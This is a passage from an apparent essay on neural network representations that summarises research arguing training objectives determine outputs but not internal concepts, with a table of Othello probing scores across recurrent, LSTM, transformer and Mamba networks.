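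Kumar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that networks can produce the same output with very different internal organisation. They suggest that ordinary training tends to break one concept into separate pieces and mix those pieces with unrelated concepts. For example, a network that draws faces might have a separate mechanism for each eye, and adjusting one of them might also change the mouth. According to *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), such faults are largely undetectable from outputs on ordinary data alone. If this is right, a goal can determine what a network does without determining which concepts it uses.

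Vafa and colleagues also studied the board game Othello, where the training objective seems to have influenced which positions networks treated as the same. Five types of network learned to predict the next move from the previous ones, and about 90% of their top predictions were legal. The researchers then gave every board position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained each network on a few labelled games. A network that relied on board positions should give the same label to two games that lead to the same position, and distinguish games that lead to different positions. The table shows how well the networks distinguished different positions, where 1 is perfect.

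| Type of network | Untrained | After learning to predict moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple recurrent network | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

All the scores fell, although the LSTM's drop is small enough to be chance. The untrained networks' higher scores don't mean that they represent Othello better. The untrained recurrent network, for example, kept different positions apart mainly because it represented nearly every game differently, including games that led to the same position.

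The trained networks were more likely to confuse two positions if both allowed the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places but got the legal moves right. We would expect these errors if a network keeps the distinctions its objective rewards.

The networks must still have kept some of the other distinctions. Two positions that allow the same moves now may allow different ones a turn later. A transformer can process the whole game again before each prediction, but a recurrent network has only its memory of the earlier moves. To keep predicting legal moves, it has to store many differences that don't affect the next move. It probably still had much of that information when it learned the random labels, but relied more on the distinctions it needed for the next move.
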